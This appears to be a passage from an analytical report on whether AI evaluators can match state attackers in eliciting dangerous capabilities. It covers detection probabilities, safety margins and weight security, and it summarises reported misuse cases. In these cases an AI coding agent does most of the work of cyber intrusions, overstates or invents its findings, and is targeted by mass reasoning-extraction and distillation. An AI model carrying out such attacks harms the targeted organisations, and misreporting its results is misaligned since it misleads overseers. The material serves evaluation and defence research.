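If the sensitivity is a constant k, the tests reveal that a model has crossed a threshold y* with probability 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). For a model two units past the threshold, evaluators notice about 86% of the time if k is 1, but only about 18% of the time if k is 0.1. These values of k are invented, and Bova and colleagues say the real distribution will usually be difficult to measure accurately. Still, the formula shows how a team could have a good record of finding what amateurs can do with a model and miss most of what only a state could do, because its tests may be barely sensitive to dangers that appear only with secret data or rare specialists.

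For misuse, however, evaluators do not need to know a model's true limit. If they get a score of 60%, it doesn't matter that a perfect team could reach 90%, as long as no attacker can get past 60%. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, so their objection to tests for misuse holds only if some attackers are better at elicitation than the evaluators.

### More time and more attackers

An attacker may do better than the evaluators simply by having more time. Suppose any competent team has a 5% chance each month of discovering a technique that unlocks a dangerous ability. Evaluators who work for one month before release would have a 5% chance of finding it, while a team that works for three years after release would have an 84% chance.

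Evaluators can narrow this gap by continuing to test after release. This helps with a closed model, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it if evaluators find a dangerous capability. With an open-weight model, a late discovery still gives defenders a warning, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

There are also more attackers than evaluators. Suppose one evaluator has a 30% chance of finding the technique, and 20 independent groups have a 15% chance each. The chance that at least one group finds it is

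1 − (1 − 0.15)^20 ≈ 96%

Each group is half as likely to succeed as the evaluator, but three of them together already have a better chance, at 39%. If the evaluator's search is also independent of theirs, there is a 67% chance that the evaluator misses the technique and at least one group finds it. An evaluator who is better than each attacker may therefore still be less likely to find the technique than all of them together.

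Real groups are not independent, which can greatly change the result. In the extreme case where all 20 use the same tools in the same way and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 15%, half the evaluator's.

Groups' results can also be correlated because they are searching for the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technique exists. If it does, each group has a 30% chance of finding it and the evaluator has a 60% chance, so everyone's overall odds are the same as before. The chance that at least one group finds it falls from 96% to about 50%, because every group fails if the technique doesn't exist, and the chance that a group finds it and the evaluator doesn't falls from 67% to 20%.

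Sharing has the opposite effect after a discovery. If the 20 groups search independently and keep their results secret, three on average will find the technique, but all 20 will have it if the first group to find it publishes it.

Attackers shared tooling in 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a variety of hackers have used ARTEX, an open-source scaffold that turns a general model into a hacking agent. They need little technical expertise, and some have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that ARTEX's users include both criminals and states.

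Evaluators can run a shared tool themselves to see roughly what many attackers would get from a model. But ARTEX came out in July 2026, so an evaluation that finished in June could not have included it. Its developer removed it in October, but modified copies and a commercial edition still circulate, so its users may become less alike over time.

### Better access for evaluators

Evaluators can make up for a smaller budget with better access, such as helpful-only models and fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart think this could justify confidence in a test for misuse, provided attackers cannot get the same access.

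The advantage evaluators gain from better access depends on what limits the attacker. With gpt-oss, that access would have given evaluators a large lead in biology over someone facing refusals, but almost none in hacking, where the model never refused and fine-tuning added little.

Evaluators lose their advantage when the weights are open or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluators and attackers are then on "essentially the same footing". A state would also have its private data and a larger staff. Barnett and Thiergart cite RAND's study for the view that determined states could already steal frontier models' weights, and they mention a leak that the French developer Mistral confirmed in 2024.

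Even for a well-protected model, giving evaluators better access to it can't supply data that only a state has, such as its private collection of software flaws. The lack of data becomes a bigger problem if a model exceeds human experts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can provide training examples of an ability that no human has, so evaluators could not use fine-tuning to bring it out systematically.

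### States that could do without the model

A state with expert hackers or weapons scientists may not bother to elicit much from a model that is less capable than those experts. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this makes sophisticated attackers less of a concern while models don't significantly exceed human abilities. Musheno's ladder of resources leads to a similar conclusion for some harms, since a well-equipped state may already have most of what a model could provide.

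This reassurance no longer holds once a model can do something the state's experts can't. The state would then have good reason to invest heavily in elicitation, and evaluators couldn't use human performance as a guide to what it might achieve.

It can also fail much earlier, because a model may be worth using for its price and speed alone. Suppose a state spends $5 million adapting a model that saves $50,000 of expert labour on each operation. The state would lose money if it ran only one operation, but over 500 it would save $25 million of labour, even if the model were no better than the experts at anything. Barnett and Thiergart likewise expect that attackers might invest in a model below human level if automation made new kinds of attack possible.

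### Safety margins in place of spending

Evaluators who can't match a state's spending could add an allowance to their result for capability they may have missed. Barnett and Thiergart recommend something similar. They want developers to set "red lines", the test results at which development must stop, much lower than they would need to if tests were reliable. But they add that nobody can be certain how large the allowance should be, because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

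The GPT-4 Turbo example shows the difficulty. Suppose the threshold on that test had been 50%. Covering the jump from 5% to 71% would have required a margin of 66 points, which would have made the test useless by putting every model over the threshold, even one that scored zero. A margin of 26 points, the amount that OpenAI's post-training added to GPT-4 in METR's study, would have left the test useful. But it would have raised the estimate only to 31%, well below the threshold, for a model that could reach 71%.

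A margin therefore works best against an attacker who does more of what the evaluators did, such as running the same agent for longer, because evaluators can measure how scores rise with spending and extend the trend. It works badly against an attacker with a different method or private data, because evaluators have no trend to extend. States are more likely than other attackers to have such methods and data.

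Companies may also be reluctant to act on a safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart expect commercial and political pressure for quick, incomplete fixes once a test result crosses a red line, and they expect some people to argue that the science is too immature to justify a pause. A large margin makes that argument easier to make, because the model has not shown the dangerous ability.

### Securing the weights instead of testing

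Developers could also assume that a state with a model's weights could bring out any dangerous ability the model has, and concentrate on keeping the weights from states. They would then not need to measure what a state could do or estimate its budget. Barnett and Thiergart recommend several layers of security against insiders and outside attackers, including states.

In 2024, they judged that the companies' security was far too weak to stop a determined state. Companies may also decide that stronger protection isn't worth the drawbacks, as Google DeepMind did for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks.

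An open-weight model's weights are already public, so security can't protect them. Good security at one developer also helps only for a limited time if others soon publish a comparable model, and UK AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking.

Even if a closed model's weights are secure, a state can use the model as any other customer would. It can't retrain the model freely, but it can build scaffolding and run long attempts for as long as it keeps its accounts. Evaluators still have to test how much a state could achieve this way.

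Evaluators' advantage in access also depends on the weights staying secure. A theft would give the state the model and undermine the tests that suggested it was safe. Security and better access are therefore not independent reasons for confidence, though a developer could present them that way.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish assumptions of this kind and justify them to outside experts. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts judged the assumptions very likely to hold. A developer worried about states would have to justify assuming either that its evaluators can outdo them or that it can keep the weights from them. The second assumption is easier for an outsider to check, because security testers can try to break in.

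### A state-sponsored campaign in 2025

States mostly keep secret what they could do with a model, but developers have caught some state-linked groups using one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

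Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes of review per four hours of work, one operator could in principle supervise about two dozen such attacks at once.

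The group used overwhelmingly standard, open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote its own code mainly to connect these tools to Claude and keep track of each attack across several days. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic still considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

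This was a modest elicitation effort. Anthropic describes a scaffold, common tools and large amounts of inference compute, which is broadly what UK AISI gives its agents. The group reached Claude through ordinary accounts, so it could not retrain the model freely. Anthropic gives no budget or token count. If the group had made ten attempts of 100 million tokens on each of the 30 targets, at the $85 per attempt that UK AISI calculated for two later Claude models, the compute would have cost about $25,000. Labour probably cost more. A competent evaluation team could have put in a similar effort, although its simulated networks might not have had defenders like a real company's.

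The campaign is also evidence against the idea that states will ignore a model they don't need. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, yet the group left most of the work to a model that made things up. It seems to have wanted the speed and scale that the model offered, as Barnett and Thiergart had suggested attackers might.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. GTG-1002 used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as many medium-risk actors, but got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own risk measure, according to TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*. If this conclusion is right, it helps evaluators, because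 they can copy good orchestration much more easily than they can recruit a state's best hackers.

### Larger investments in 2026

Later groups put more work into the software around the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

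GTG-20006 automated much of its operation, from registering phishing websites to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group could repeat this step in private as often as it liked, and could clearly tell each time whether it had worked. Princeton's simulated attacker made most of its gains under the same conditions, so a test that allows only a few attempts would badly underestimate this part of the operation.

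Another group, GTG-10007, used Claude to look for unknown software flaws around the clock. It compiled its own knowledge base of likely weaknesses, had agents write attacks based on them, and tested the attacks on copies of the products in its own laboratory. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, but does not attribute it to a government.

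If undergraduates can use a model to build a private collection of software flaws, states are no longer the only ones able to have one. This makes criminal groups more dangerous than one would expect from their budgets. Evaluators could also reduce the state's advantage by having a model search for new flaws and using the results in fine-tuning and testing, as long as they reported the flaws to the software's makers. A state would probably still have a larger collection, gathered over many years.

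Some state-linked hackers seem to have invested far less. Microsoft attributed an October attack through the backup company ConnectWise to a China-aligned group that used ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The group tried to break into more than 2,250 customers' systems, and the security company Huntress found that it had compromised at least 162. Anyone could download the original scaffold for free, so an evaluator could have started from the same point.

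Outside hacking, the cases in Anthropic's report mostly involve saving labour. In Yemen, a group developing guided rockets used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, and its one known test launch appears to have failed. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models while planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.

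These cases fit the view that a state's scientists gain little from a weak model, but they are much less informative about current models. Anthropic used to be confident that its models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it says it can no longer give that assurance.

The most expensive efforts in the report came from companies. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of illicit distillation, the covert collection of a model's answers to train another model. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange cost one cent, the total would be about $1.5 million, and at ten cents about $15 million, which is more than RAND's limit for a standard state operation. The operators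 may have paid much less, because Anthropic says that such networks often use stolen cards and credentials.

Anthropic also describes a developer that sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning, and then used the techniques that worked at scale. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators don't have to rule out what a team could find by trying a hundred strategies, and this developer tried more than a hundred times as many. It was collecting training data, but a state could search for dangerous abilities the same way.

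Distillation also gives an organisation some of what it would gain from stealing the weights. The organisation gets its own model, trained on the original's answers, which it can retrain with nobody monitoring it. Anthropic found in its own research that such a model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping these rivals and has published only a small sample of its evidence, so its accusations warrant some caution. If they are correct, a developer could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose part of the advantage in access that its evaluators depend on.

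### Campaigns that nobody detected

Threat reports cover only the campaigns that somebody noticed. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what they do with other companies' models. It also chooses which cases to publish, and Martin notes that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran it on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. The FBI's figure of 1,600 control panels leaves out those on private networks or behind firewalls, so the true number is probably much higher.

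The best-resourced attackers may also be the hardest to catch. Suppose states run ten campaigns, eight requiring modest effort and two requiring very large effort. If developers detect half of the modest campaigns but only 5% of the large ones, they will detect an average of 4 modest campaigns and 0.1 large ones. About 98% of detected campaigns would then be modest, compared with 80% of all campaigns.

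A state can avoid developers' monitoring completely by running an open-weight or stolen model on its own computers. Investigators might then learn of its work only from an attack, and only if they could tell that the state had used a model. The published cases therefore provide the least evidence about the attackers that evaluators would find hardest to match, since evaluators would have no better access to models than such a state.
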